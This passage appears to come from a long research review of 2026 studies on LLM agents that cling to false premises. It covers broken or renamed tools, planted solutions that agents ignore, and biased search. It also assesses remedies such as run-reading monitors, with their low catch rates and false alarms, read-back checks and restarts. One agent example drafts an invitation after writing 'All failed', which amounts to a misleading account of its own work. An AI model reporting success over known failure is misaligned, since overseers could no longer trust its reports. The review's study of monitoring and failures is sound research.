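One run of MiMo-V2.5 resembles the sudo run. A user asked for a meeting on a Tuesday morning, just after a different group of tools had become the working one. The agent called tools from the two broken groups eight times and never tried the third group. It concluded, "All tools return false for morning availability," and drafted an email asking for alternative days. The agent had treated the broken tools' results as evidence that nobody was free, and a single call to any of the five tools it hadn't tried could have corrected this belief.

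The tools' replies made this mistake easy, because "false" could mean either that the tool was broken or that it had found no free time. Ye also tested a clearer message that described the tool as temporarily unavailable, and it barely changed the main score. But that test covered only a few runs of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it is unknown whether a clearer message would have helped MiMo-V2.5.

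DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early and stick with it. In one run it chose the group that worked first and ignored both later changes. On turn 41 it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then took a meeting time from a time zone comparison tool and drafted the invitation anyway. It did much the same on each of the next 24 turns. It never wrote that the job was impossible, and it didn't look for a tool that worked.

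How widely an agent searches also depends on how its tools are described. In another test, Ye presented five groups of tools either as complementary parts of one service or as rival providers that do the same job. GPT-5.5 used all five groups per turn under the first description and about one under the second. Some of its caution in the meeting task may therefore come from how the tools were described.

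### Tools that swap names

In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_fc40`, so an agent had to call each one to discover what it did. In one test, agents did five tasks in a row, and seven of the tools swapped names before each new task. Toh and colleagues counted how often an agent called a name that no longer did what it used to, which they treat as a measure of "belief inertia".

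Qwen 3.6 27B had the highest average, with 3.67 such calls per task. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93. Some of these calls were necessary, because an agent normally discovers that a name has changed by calling the old one. A low average can also result from giving up, since agents that give up make few calls of any kind. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged only 0.02, but it solved no tasks.

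One run shows inertia more clearly than the averages do. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using `fn_fc40` to search for files. After the swap, calls to that name returned empty results. Like the MiMo agent, it mistook its tool's behavior for evidence about the world, and concluded that its search terms were wrong. It kept calling the same name with new terms, at one point suggesting that the filename might end in a number.

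Stronger models recovered. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all five tasks in all 20 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90 percent of its attempts. But they searched inefficiently. If a name now runs a different tool, an agent can try that tool's old name next, and repeating this step finds the missing tool within six extra calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro took this step no more often than chance would predict, and Sonnet 5 only slightly more often. More reasoning time raised Sonnet 5's completion rate from 60 to 100 percent but didn't make it take this step more often. This inefficiency is a milder problem than lock-in, because the agents knew that something had changed and kept looking for the missing tool.

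### What small models and staged changes leave open

*Experience Rot* has the cleanest design of these studies, but it did not test any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The other results don't settle how those companies' best models would do. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled renamed or broken tools well, but those tools gave them feedback. Without feedback, as with the outdated ban, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 were vulnerable. A stronger model might therefore still write `attendees` if the calendar accepted it. A model's size may matter less than whether it habitually checks its work, since Qwen3.8-Flash recovered nearly every time just by reading back what it had done. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5 or its successors.

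Xu and colleagues also ran every model in the same minimal scaffold. Many scaffolds in practical use add planning or checking steps, and a scaffold that read back every write to check it would presumably prevent most of these failures, whatever the model believed.

The researchers measured these failure rates after changes they had staged. The developers of a real calendar might rename a field once in several years, or several times in a month if they are still building it. One could roughly estimate the harm by multiplying the 51 percent failure rate in the bottom row of the calendar table by the share of tasks that follow such a change, but none of these studies measured that share.

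The tasks are also short. An agent that leaves the guests off an event makes one wrong call and stops, so no later steps build on the error. The runs with broken tools last longer, but each meeting is a separate job, so failing at one does not make the next harder.

Most importantly, few of these agents invented a limit. Xu and colleagues taught agents methods that had worked, and Nakayashiki wrote the ban into the notes. By contrast, the belief in the sudo run was never true. The closest matches to that run are the agent that gave up on placing blocks and the one that decided nobody was free on Tuesday morning, and each is a single case. A more direct experiment could adapt the calendar so that an operation fails with an ambiguous error during the earlier task, then works without notice during the final one. An agent that retried the operation would succeed at once, and the researchers could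 count how many went straight to a workaround.

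## Experiments that show agents the correction and watch whether they use it

An agent may keep a false belief because it never finds evidence against it, or because it finds the evidence and doesn't use it. Searching more widely helps only in the first case. Nakayashiki's agents were an example of that case, since they dropped the outdated ban once they saw the right record. Other researchers have placed useful information where an agent will see it, to observe what the agent does.

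### An answer left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench; SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix reported faults in real software; and AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps by typing commands. In the first two, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

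They then counted an agent as discovering the solution if the file or command appeared in its terminal output. They counted it as interacting with the solution if any of its commands mentioned the file or command, even just to read the file. The table shows how often each happened over ten attempts per task.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | GLM-4.7 (Z.AI) | Command A Reasoning (Cohere), trained on terminal tasks |
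|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% discovered, 37% interacted | 79% discovered, 50% interacted | 80% discovered, 50% interacted |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% discovered, 17% interacted | 53% discovered, 6% interacted | 94% discovered, 15% interacted |
| AppWorld | 98% discovered, 0.5% interacted | 100% discovered, 0.3% interacted | 91% discovered, 6% interacted |

The planted solutions therefore helped much less than they could have. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5 to 55.9 percent, and on SWE-Bench it rose by only one percentage point. Fewer tools, more reasoning and more insistent prompts all made agents more likely to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the Cohere model used it in about 63 percent of the runs in which they saw it, so Engländer and colleagues overstate the result for that benchmark when they say that even the best combination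 of these changes left most solutions unused.

### Restraint or blindness

One objection is that the low rates may reflect good behavior. A file called `solution.sh` looks like an answer key, and a well-behaved agent might leave it alone to avoid cheating.

Engländer and colleagues tested the objection by using GLM-4.7 to analyze what agents wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the solution, in runs where they never used it. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9 percent of these runs. In more than 96 percent of these SWE-Bench runs, agents never mentioned the solution. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, then immediately looked up phone contacts.

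An agent's written reasoning can omit its real reasons, so this evidence isn't conclusive. In 45 percent of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but didn't use it, it mentioned the solution without planning to use it, and in some of those runs it may have chosen to hold back without saying so. Two other facts are stronger evidence against deliberate restraint. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found before starting the task, so an agent that didn't open the solution file was disobeying an instruction. And when the researchers named the file `README.md`, which doesn't suggest an answer key, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5 percent of runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was named `solution.sh`.

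The `README.md` result also limits what the experiment can show about false beliefs. An agent that leaves a file closed has seen only its name, so on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench the agents mostly failed to open a source of evidence, rather than reading the answer and disregarding it. AppWorld comes closer to testing whether agents disregard an answer they have read, because the help text stated what the command did. But it is also harder to rule out that agents there deliberately held back, since nothing in the prompt told them to try every command.

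A planted solution also doesn't contradict anything the agent believes. An agent that ignores it may have its own good plan, like the chess players who overlooked the shorter mate while they had a longer one in mind. A closer test for lock-in would plant a single true fact, such as "this account already has root privileges", in the output of a command that the agent has to run anyway.

### What narrow training does

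Engländer and colleagues also trained two versions of Cohere's model further on successful runs, one on runs from a broad range of terminal tasks and the other only on runs from AppWorld tasks. They tested both on AppWorld with the planted command.

The specialist solved 44 percent of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 35 percent for the generalist. But given ten attempts, it used the planted solution at least once on only 27 percent of tasks, compared with 42 percent for the generalist. Across three training runs of each version, the ranges for this second measure do not overlap (21 to 33 percent for the specialist and 37 to 47 percent for the generalist). The generalist also solved slightly more tasks when given ten attempts, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

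This looks like the effect of practice in Luchins's water jar experiments. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the environment never contradicts the plan in the training runs, so a model learns to look for what it expects. Their choice of examples may have added to this, because they kept only the shortest successful run for each task, which favours runs that did not stop to look around.

Specialization did not always have this effect. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software repairs used the planted file in 21 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for the terminal generalist. That comparison includes only one training run of the specialist. The evidence against narrow training is therefore suggestive and comes mainly from one benchmark.

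### Where the correction gets lost

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tracked whether a search returned the evidence, whether the agent opened it, and whether the answer reflected it. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. An agent had eight calls to divide between searching and opening documents. In some runs the user added a wrong guess, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane", and asked the agent to check.

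The table compares runs with and without the wrong guess. All figures are falls in percentage points.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs that retrieved evidence against the guess | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

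Models can make the same mistake for different reasons. The two GPT models often failed to retrieve the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but left it unopened. The other three models that did worse opened it about as often as before. MiniMax M2.5 wrongly named the user's candidate in 45 percent of the runs where it had opened a document against that candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

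Some of this may be deference to the user rather than lock-in. The search tool also matched keywords, so an agent that typed the suggested name into a query got back documents about that name. Its searches would look biased even if it had no tendency to confirm the guess.

In other settings the agent sees the evidence but explains it away. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play puzzle games by clicking and dragging on a screen. In two of the six games, a legal move can make the level unsolvable without warning, and later moves then stop working. Agents mostly took the rejected moves for missed clicks. That is a false premise about the cause of a failure, much like the MiMo agent's belief that nobody was free on Tuesday morning.

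The agents restarted when they were told that the board was lost, which shows that they could act on the fact once they had it. Most then played into another dead end, so the missing fact was only part of the difficulty, as with the nine-dot problem. The human player in the study was also slow to recognize lost boards. On Nut and Bolt boards that were already lost, the player made a median of five moves before undoing a move or restarting, but still went on to complete every objective.

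An agent may also accept a criticism without knowing how to answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers told agents to get feedback from AI reviewers during research projects. The agents typically dealt with minor comments, added qualifications or retreated to less ambitious hypotheses, but left the central criticisms unresolved. The researchers attributed this to weak creative problem solving. Redesigning an experiment is much harder than retyping `mkdir` without `sudo`, so failing to do it is poor evidence that the agents still believed in their original plans.

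The puzzles in *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) include worked examples that an agent can use to test any rule it comes up with. Most wrong answers came from agents that did not test their rule against these examples.

Agents often correct wrong conclusions within a run when the environment keeps giving them feedback. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) covers ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. In 119 successful runs, agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76 percent. People corrected 11 of 15. The agents' figure leaves out failed runs, where uncorrected errors are presumably more common, so it isn't a general recovery rate.

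### Solutions good enough to stop at

A false belief isn't the only reason to stop looking. In JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues' *Failing to Explore* (2026), agents had a fixed number of queries to find the best value in a hidden environment that also contained easy but inferior solutions. There were three tasks:

- In HillSearch, the agent picks points between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at each. The curve has many moderate peaks and one very high, narrow one.
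- In TreeSearch, the agent uncovers a branching tree one node at a time. Trap branches pay well at first and then hardly improve, while good branches start low and keep rising.
- In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets a list of true-or-false variables and learns how many hidden conditions it has met. One condition counts many times over, but nothing in the score points towards it until the agent meets it exactly.

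Only the best value found counted, so a disappointing query didn't lower the score, though it used up a query that could have been made elsewhere. JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. The HillSearch program uses 80 percent of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest on points close to the best one so far.

With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85 percent of the maximum on HillSearch, 58 percent on TreeSearch and 68 percent on MaxSatSearch. The simple programs reached 94, 94 and 77 percent on the same tasks. On TreeSearch, GPT-5 also did worse than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, which reached 75 percent. GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks at this budget when it reasoned first. In one run, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, became trapped in a branch of the tree, following it to the end however little it was gaining.

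The comparison somewhat favors the simple programs, because the researchers knew that a better solution was hidden far from the obvious ones and chose programs that search widely. On a curve with no narrow peak, it would be sensible to spend most queries near the best point so far. But the agents had instructions to maximize the score, and a single early success gives an agent little information about the rest of the range.

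These agents also differ from the one in the sudo run in that they may not have believed anything false. An agent that keeps querying near a moderate peak may accept that higher peaks could exist. Such an agent resembles the chess players in Sheridan and Reingold's study who settled for a good enough move.

Newer models search well when there is no second-best goal that might tempt them to stop early. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on maps of this kind, where an agent had to find a goal and all its prerequisites. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Across the models, wasted moves during exploration predicted failure very closely, while mistakes in using what an agent had already found barely predicted it. The link between exploration and failure is partly built into the task,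 because an agent can't reach a goal it hasn't found.

### When the first route closes

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can switch to another solution when their first is blocked. The researchers gave agents 830 questions about databases and a searchable library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. When an agent called the first function it needed, the researchers disabled that function and returned a message saying that it was unavailable and that the agent should try a different one.

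| Model | Correct without the failure | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 23% |

These agents faced a real limit and had an explicit message about it, so they had no false belief about the first function to correct. Their main trouble was finding another. In 53 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12 to 26 percent, it appeared but the agent never used it. When Qwen 2.5 could see only the three functions it needed, disabling one barely hurt its performance.

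Wang and colleagues also removed every working solution to see whether agents would recognize an impossible task. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its budget ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. A single persistence score would be misleading because persistence wastes steps when a task is impossible, as with Qwen 2.5, but a model that tends to give up, like Llama 3.3, could miss a solution that exists. All these models are old, and the result needs to be repeated on current ones.

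Park, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Path*, looked at how far agents move when they do change approach. They wrote ten escape-room scenarios with a total of 56 solution paths. An agent had four attempts at each scenario, and any path it had used was closed on later attempts. Among the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most paths, 30, and GPT-5.4 found 27. Four graduate students averaged about 45.

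Blocked agents tended to swap one tool for another while keeping the same idea. In one run, GPT-5.4 decided that a sticky note held the code for a safe and tried three versions of the code in a row, without considering whether the note belonged to something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered a wider range of tools. Faced with a rusted gate, it thought of using a pipe, a coin, detergent and a laundry basket, but only to force or loosen the gate. It looked flexible but kept to its first plan, rather like the fixated trainee doctors in Rudolph's simulation.

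Park and colleagues describe late changes of approach as a weakness of both model families, but they did not measure when the changes happened, so the study doesn't show how many steps agents lose by switching late. The comparison with people is also uneven, because agents could see only their last ten steps, while the students had no such limit on their memory. An agent that has lost the record of a failure may repeat it without being fixated.

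### Defending an investment

People also persist with failing projects because they have put money or reputation into them, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with a classic business exercise. A company has invested $10 million in one of two divisions. Five years later, the model learns how that division has done and divides another $20 million between the two. People in the original study invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

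| Model's role | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Chose the division, which did badly | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Investor | Inherited the choice, which did badly | Gave it $5.18 million |
| Investor | Chose the division, which did well | Gave it $14.41 million |
| Investor | Inherited the choice, which did well | Gave it $14.19 million |
| Adviser | Executive wants to reinvest after bad results | Agreed in 0% of runs |
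| Adviser | Executive wants to reinvest after good results | Agreed in 5.6% of runs |
| One of two models | One decides and the other advises | Escalated in 46.2% of runs |
| One of two models | Both decide as equals | Escalated in 99.2% of runs |
| Executive with a personal stake | Has championed a failing division for over 20 years | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

As an investor, the model cut funding after bad results, and cut it slightly more when it had made the first choice itself, which is the opposite of what people do. The model's refusals as an adviser are harder to interpret, because it also rejected nearly every plan to reinvest after good results.

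The two high rates of escalation are weak evidence. For the paired models, Barkett and colleagues report that one division received an average share of 46 percent in one condition and 99 percent in the other, but 49 percent overall. Those figures can't all be right, since the two groups were almost the same size. The last study had no comparison group. Its prompt also described an executive with a divorce, a child's college fees and stock options tied to the failing division, so funding the division may simply have served the executive's interests.

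Escalation and false premise lock-in can produce the same log, in which an agent keeps working on something that is failing. Someone defending an investment may continue because of what they have already spent, which is a bad reason. If they already know the investment is failing, they learn nothing from hearing the results again. In a lock-in, the agent's reason for continuing would be good if its premise were true, so correcting the premise removes that reason.

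Changing who did the earlier work is one way to separate the two. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten searches along a dead end and measured how often they switched to a productive line of search. Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead end than after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The rate fell by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of runs after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5 percent after the dead end.

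In a separate comparison, researchers presented the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. Whose work it was made no detectable difference to any model. Agents that persisted to protect their own work should have abandoned another assistant's more readily, so these agents more likely used the record as a guide to where to search next. However, the researchers had written the records themselves. In a smaller exploratory test, agents ran the dead-end searches themselves, and those that reached an ordinary page of search results generally switched.

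## Tests of ways to detect and break lock-in in agents

An overseer who could tell which runs had locked in could intervene in only those. The simplest way to find them is to have a second model read each run as it happens.

### Reading unfinished runs

Zhao and colleagues tested such a monitor. They took 600 runs, half of them failures, and cut them off at various points to make 2,659 unfinished runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one without being told the outcome and judged whether the run had already passed its lock-in step. The monitor received only the task's name in one version of the test, and also the main requirements in the other.

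The monitor's alarms were correct 82 percent of the time. But it detected only 18.2 percent of lock-ins when given the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the requirements. Its median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came no earlier than the lock-in step.

Out of 100 runs that lock in, the monitor would flag about 29 when given the requirements, only four to nine of them before lock-in. It would also raise about six false alarms on healthy runs.

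The figure of six false alarms is based on a test in which half the runs failed. The monitor raised false alarms 2 to 3 percent of the time on early parts of successful runs. If the 100 locked-in runs were mixed with 900 healthy ones, that rate would produce 18 to 27 false alarms, and only 52 to 62 percent of alarms would be correct. Checking each run several times would add more false alarms.

A late alarm still has some value, because many agents continue long after lock-in and an overseer could stop them before they take most of those steps. An overseer who knows the missing fact might even help the agent succeed.

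Giving the monitor the requirements raised its catch rate for false premises from 15 to 32 percent. In the sudo run, the requirements would have shown that a directory in `/root` was the wrong result, but not that the agent was root. Running `id` would have shown that. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that could read but not run commands, so it is unknown how much better one with its own terminal would do.

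### Comparing repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They ran an agent on the same question several times and measured how similar its hidden states were at the same step of each run.

Their measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. For *n* runs with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the formulas are

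cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Sim = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

An agent built on Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions that required it to look things up, ten times each. For each question, Mehta and Datta measured how similar the agent's hidden states were across the 45 possible pairs of runs, and how much the number of steps varied between runs. Questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step tended to have less variation in the number of steps. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12 percent of the differences in variability between questions.

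Much of this correlation arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and also behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did (−0.63). After Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states' correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. On the harder half of the questions, there was no correlation even without this control.

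The measure also does not show whether a stable agent is right. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.93 on the 21 where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A monitor that used three partial runs per question could separate stable questions from variable ones fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The monitor needs the extra runs and access to the model's hidden states, which companies seldom give for their best models. It would also miss any false premise that arises in every run. For example, if a missing sudo program always misled the agent, its runs would agree and look reliable.

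Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour was 28 percent less variable than with a neutral message of the same length, but no more accurate. They advise against general use of the prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

### Making agents check

Without a reliable detector, developers can try to make every agent check more. Xu and colleagues tested several ways to do this on agents that had learned an outdated method for using a calendar or task list. The table shows how often the agents then completed a task correctly.

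| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | Not tested |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | Not tested |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | Not tested |

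When the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, agents followed it on 98 percent of first tasks but only 4 percent of second ones. By the second task they had read the old documentation, which may have made them more confident in the old method. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an engineering report, also found reminders less effective as system messages. The agent's developers had more success with specific advice, such as to read a file again, than with a general "try again", but they give no figures. Some early reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them.

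Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. Reading back the result works in more cases but takes an average of 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 4.0 when nothing was added. Over 100 tasks that follow a change, it adds 250 calls and saves 45 tasks, or fewer than six extra calls per task saved. If only one task in 100 follows a change, it could take up to about 550 extra calls per task saved. The true figure would be lower, because some of the extra calls were corrections that unchanged tasks don't need.

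Having the service return the stored record took fewer calls, at 4.6 per task. But in 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the record showed the mistake and the agent did nothing about it.

An example of checking can also lead agents to check their own results. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a history written to include a read-back, the agents read back their next result in 84 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent when they had done the earlier task on their own. One worked example is easy to add, but nobody has tested whether its effect lasts through a long session.

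All of these agents wrongly believed that an action had worked. Read-back could also help an agent that wrongly believes an action has failed. In the sudo run, for example, listing `/srv` after step 2 would have shown the new directory. Read-back can't help an agent that never tries the action.

### Making agents notice

When Engländer and colleagues planted a complete solution in the agent's environment, several changes made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more likely to use it. The last column shows how each change affected success on the ordinary benchmark, with no solution planted.

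| Change | Benchmark | Used the solution | Ordinary success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from low to high | Terminal-Bench | 11% to 37% | 19% to 45% |
| Instruction to investigate every file | Terminal-Bench | 23% to 37% | 40% to 45% |
| Removing the file-editing tool | SWE-Bench, SWE-agent scaffold | 8% to 16% | 51% to 6% |

More reasoning helped the most, but it made runs longer and more expensive. The extra reasoning made almost no difference on AppWorld, where agents nearly always ignored the command that returned the solution.

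Removing the editing tool from SWE-agent roughly doubled its use of the solution but left it almost unable to do its ordinary tasks. Performance on those tasks fell much less in a second scaffold, built around typed commands. Engländer and colleagues write that the settings that make agents most curious also produce the best ordinary results. That holds for their prompts and for reasoning effort, but not for tools.

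They also had a program message the agent when it first saw the solution file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 percent, and the success rate with the solution planted rose from 56 to 60 percent. The program could time the message because it knew where the answer was, which someone overseeing a real run usually wouldn't know. Three attempts to train the habit into a model failed, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through training runs.

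### Treating beliefs as hypotheses

A more ambitious approach is to have the agent record its beliefs in a form it can test. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, keep a set of rules outside the model, each stating that if condition *C* holds and the agent takes action *A*, result *Y* will follow. A rule goes through several stages:

1. The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it.
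2. If the result is a surprise, or if an unknown could change the next decision, the system writes down one or more hypotheses.
3. Later actions test them, or the agent runs an experiment after fixing what would count for and against each one.
4. A hypothesis can guide decisions only after it has enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests.
5. Counterexamples narrow the rule, suspend it or retire it.

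In such a system, the agent's belief that it lacked permission would have started as a hypothesis based on one error message. The agent could have tested it, for example by running `mkdir` alone, but could not have used it to justify building the directory elsewhere.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66 percent of the time when its learned rules could affect its decisions, compared with 43 percent in a matched system where they could not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76 and 45 percent. The experiments use up some of the actions allowed for a task, but agents needed fewer decisions overall because they repeated fewer failed procedures.

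In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors, the key that opened a door changed without notice halfway through a series of episodes. EvoBelief solved 70 percent of episodes in series not used to develop it, while the matched system solved 1 percent. The tasks also had other hidden rules that an agent could hardly guess, which explains the matched system's near-zero score. On an easier version, the matched system solved about half the episodes and EvoBelief about 80 percent.

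The method has a weakness with rules that say an action is impossible. It runs an experiment only if no accepted rule already answers the question. When a key stops working, the agent finds out the next time it uses the key. But if an action that was impossible becomes possible, the agent has no reason to try it. The agent could also accept a false rule of this kind after testing an action badly several times, for instance by repeatedly placing blocks at the wrong height. The published tests don't isolate either problem.

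### Editing the history

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, showed that deleting a misleading mistake from an agent's history can backfire. Their agents filled in grids such as weekly plans by looking up a value for each square and entering it. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same point with different versions of the history.

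| History | Next few unfinished squares filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value, but agents did worse with it because the grid still held the wrong one. They may have treated that square as finished, but this can't fully explain the loss, since most of it came from other squares.

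The truthful note is a strong remedy, but writing it requires already knowing the answer. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value kept most of the benefit, while one that pointed out the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

A second experiment more closely resembles the sudo run. After an agent changed a database in AppWorld, the researchers varied whether the history reported success or failure and, separately, whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often agents completed the whole task.

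| What the history reported | Change present | Change absent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

The agents in the lower left cell were in much the same position as the one whose `mkdir` had worked without its noticing. The false report of failure lowered their success rate by about 10 percentage points. In tasks where the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 percent after a true report of success. However, the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which is a stronger false claim than `sudo: not found`.

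### Starting again

A restart discards the agent's false belief along with everything else it has learned. Jain and Vedam (2026) point out in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the new attempt is to succeed. Suppose 50 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor classifies 90 percent of runs correctly, stopping 45 of the failing runs and 5 that would have succeeded. If no restarted run succeeds, restarting loses 5 successes. If 80 percent succeed, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes, a net gain of 35 with the same monitor accuracy.

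Jain and Vedam measured real restarts in a study of 194 runs on 19 faults in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a run was still unsolved after 16 model calls, they compared continuing it with using the remaining calls for a fresh attempt. Restarting raised one model's success rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered another's by 42.3 points. The gain came from a single failed run and did not reappear on new tasks. Clearing the conversation while keeping the agent's files changed how runs failed but not how many succeeded.

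Nineteen tasks from one library are a poor basis for a general rule, and the researchers did not separate runs with a false premise from other failures. A restart should help more if the agent formed its belief by chance, because a new attempt may then avoid it. In the sudo run, however, a new attempt would get the same error message.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) offers a mathematical argument for clearing the conversation before retrying. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, and each has a 5 percent chance of error. The agent completes all ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the record of a failed attempt raises the chance of error to 10 percent per call, the success rate falls to about 35 percent. The mathematical model assumes that the record raises the chance of error, so it can't show how often this happens.

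*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, found that 31 percent of failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. It also points out that deleting a failed step from the history restores the exact text that led to it, so a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same mistake again. After a failure, the history has to differ from what it was before, preferably without including the failed command.

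A false premise can also survive in the agent's files. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents series of 20 requests for the same software project. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent had no memory of earlier mistakes and no warning about them, but it worked on the code left by the previous request. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

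### Asking another model

Review by a second model helps only if that model can tell good work from bad. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, without saying who had written it. The models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

Reviewers did better in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which had an independent critic examine an agent's work and send back problems for it to fix. This raised scores by 21.2 percentage points when the critic worked from the agent's changes and by 13.2 when it worked from the log of the run. When the critic also had to inspect the result visually, the gains were 23.8 and 21.6 points, respectively. Review added 13 to 25 percent to the cost of runs on Terminal-Bench. In the paper's examples, the critic ran a case that the agent had overlooked and reported the failure, which is harder to dismiss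 than an opinion.

The log may have been less useful because it contains the agent's own account of events. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) shows how strongly another model's answer can influence a reviewer. The reviewers first answered questions alone and then reviewed a different model's answers. When the reviewer had been right and the other model wrong, the reviewer kept its correct answer 65 percent of the time in mathematics and 44 percent of the time on knowledge questions. When shown their own earlier answers instead, reviewers kept their correct answers 99.8 and 91 percent of the time.

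Hiding the earlier conversation may not be enough by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model found more errors when it reviewed its work in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data after excluding one questionable run. The new session scored 28.6 and the original session 27.1 on a 100-point scale that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, a difference that could be due to chance.

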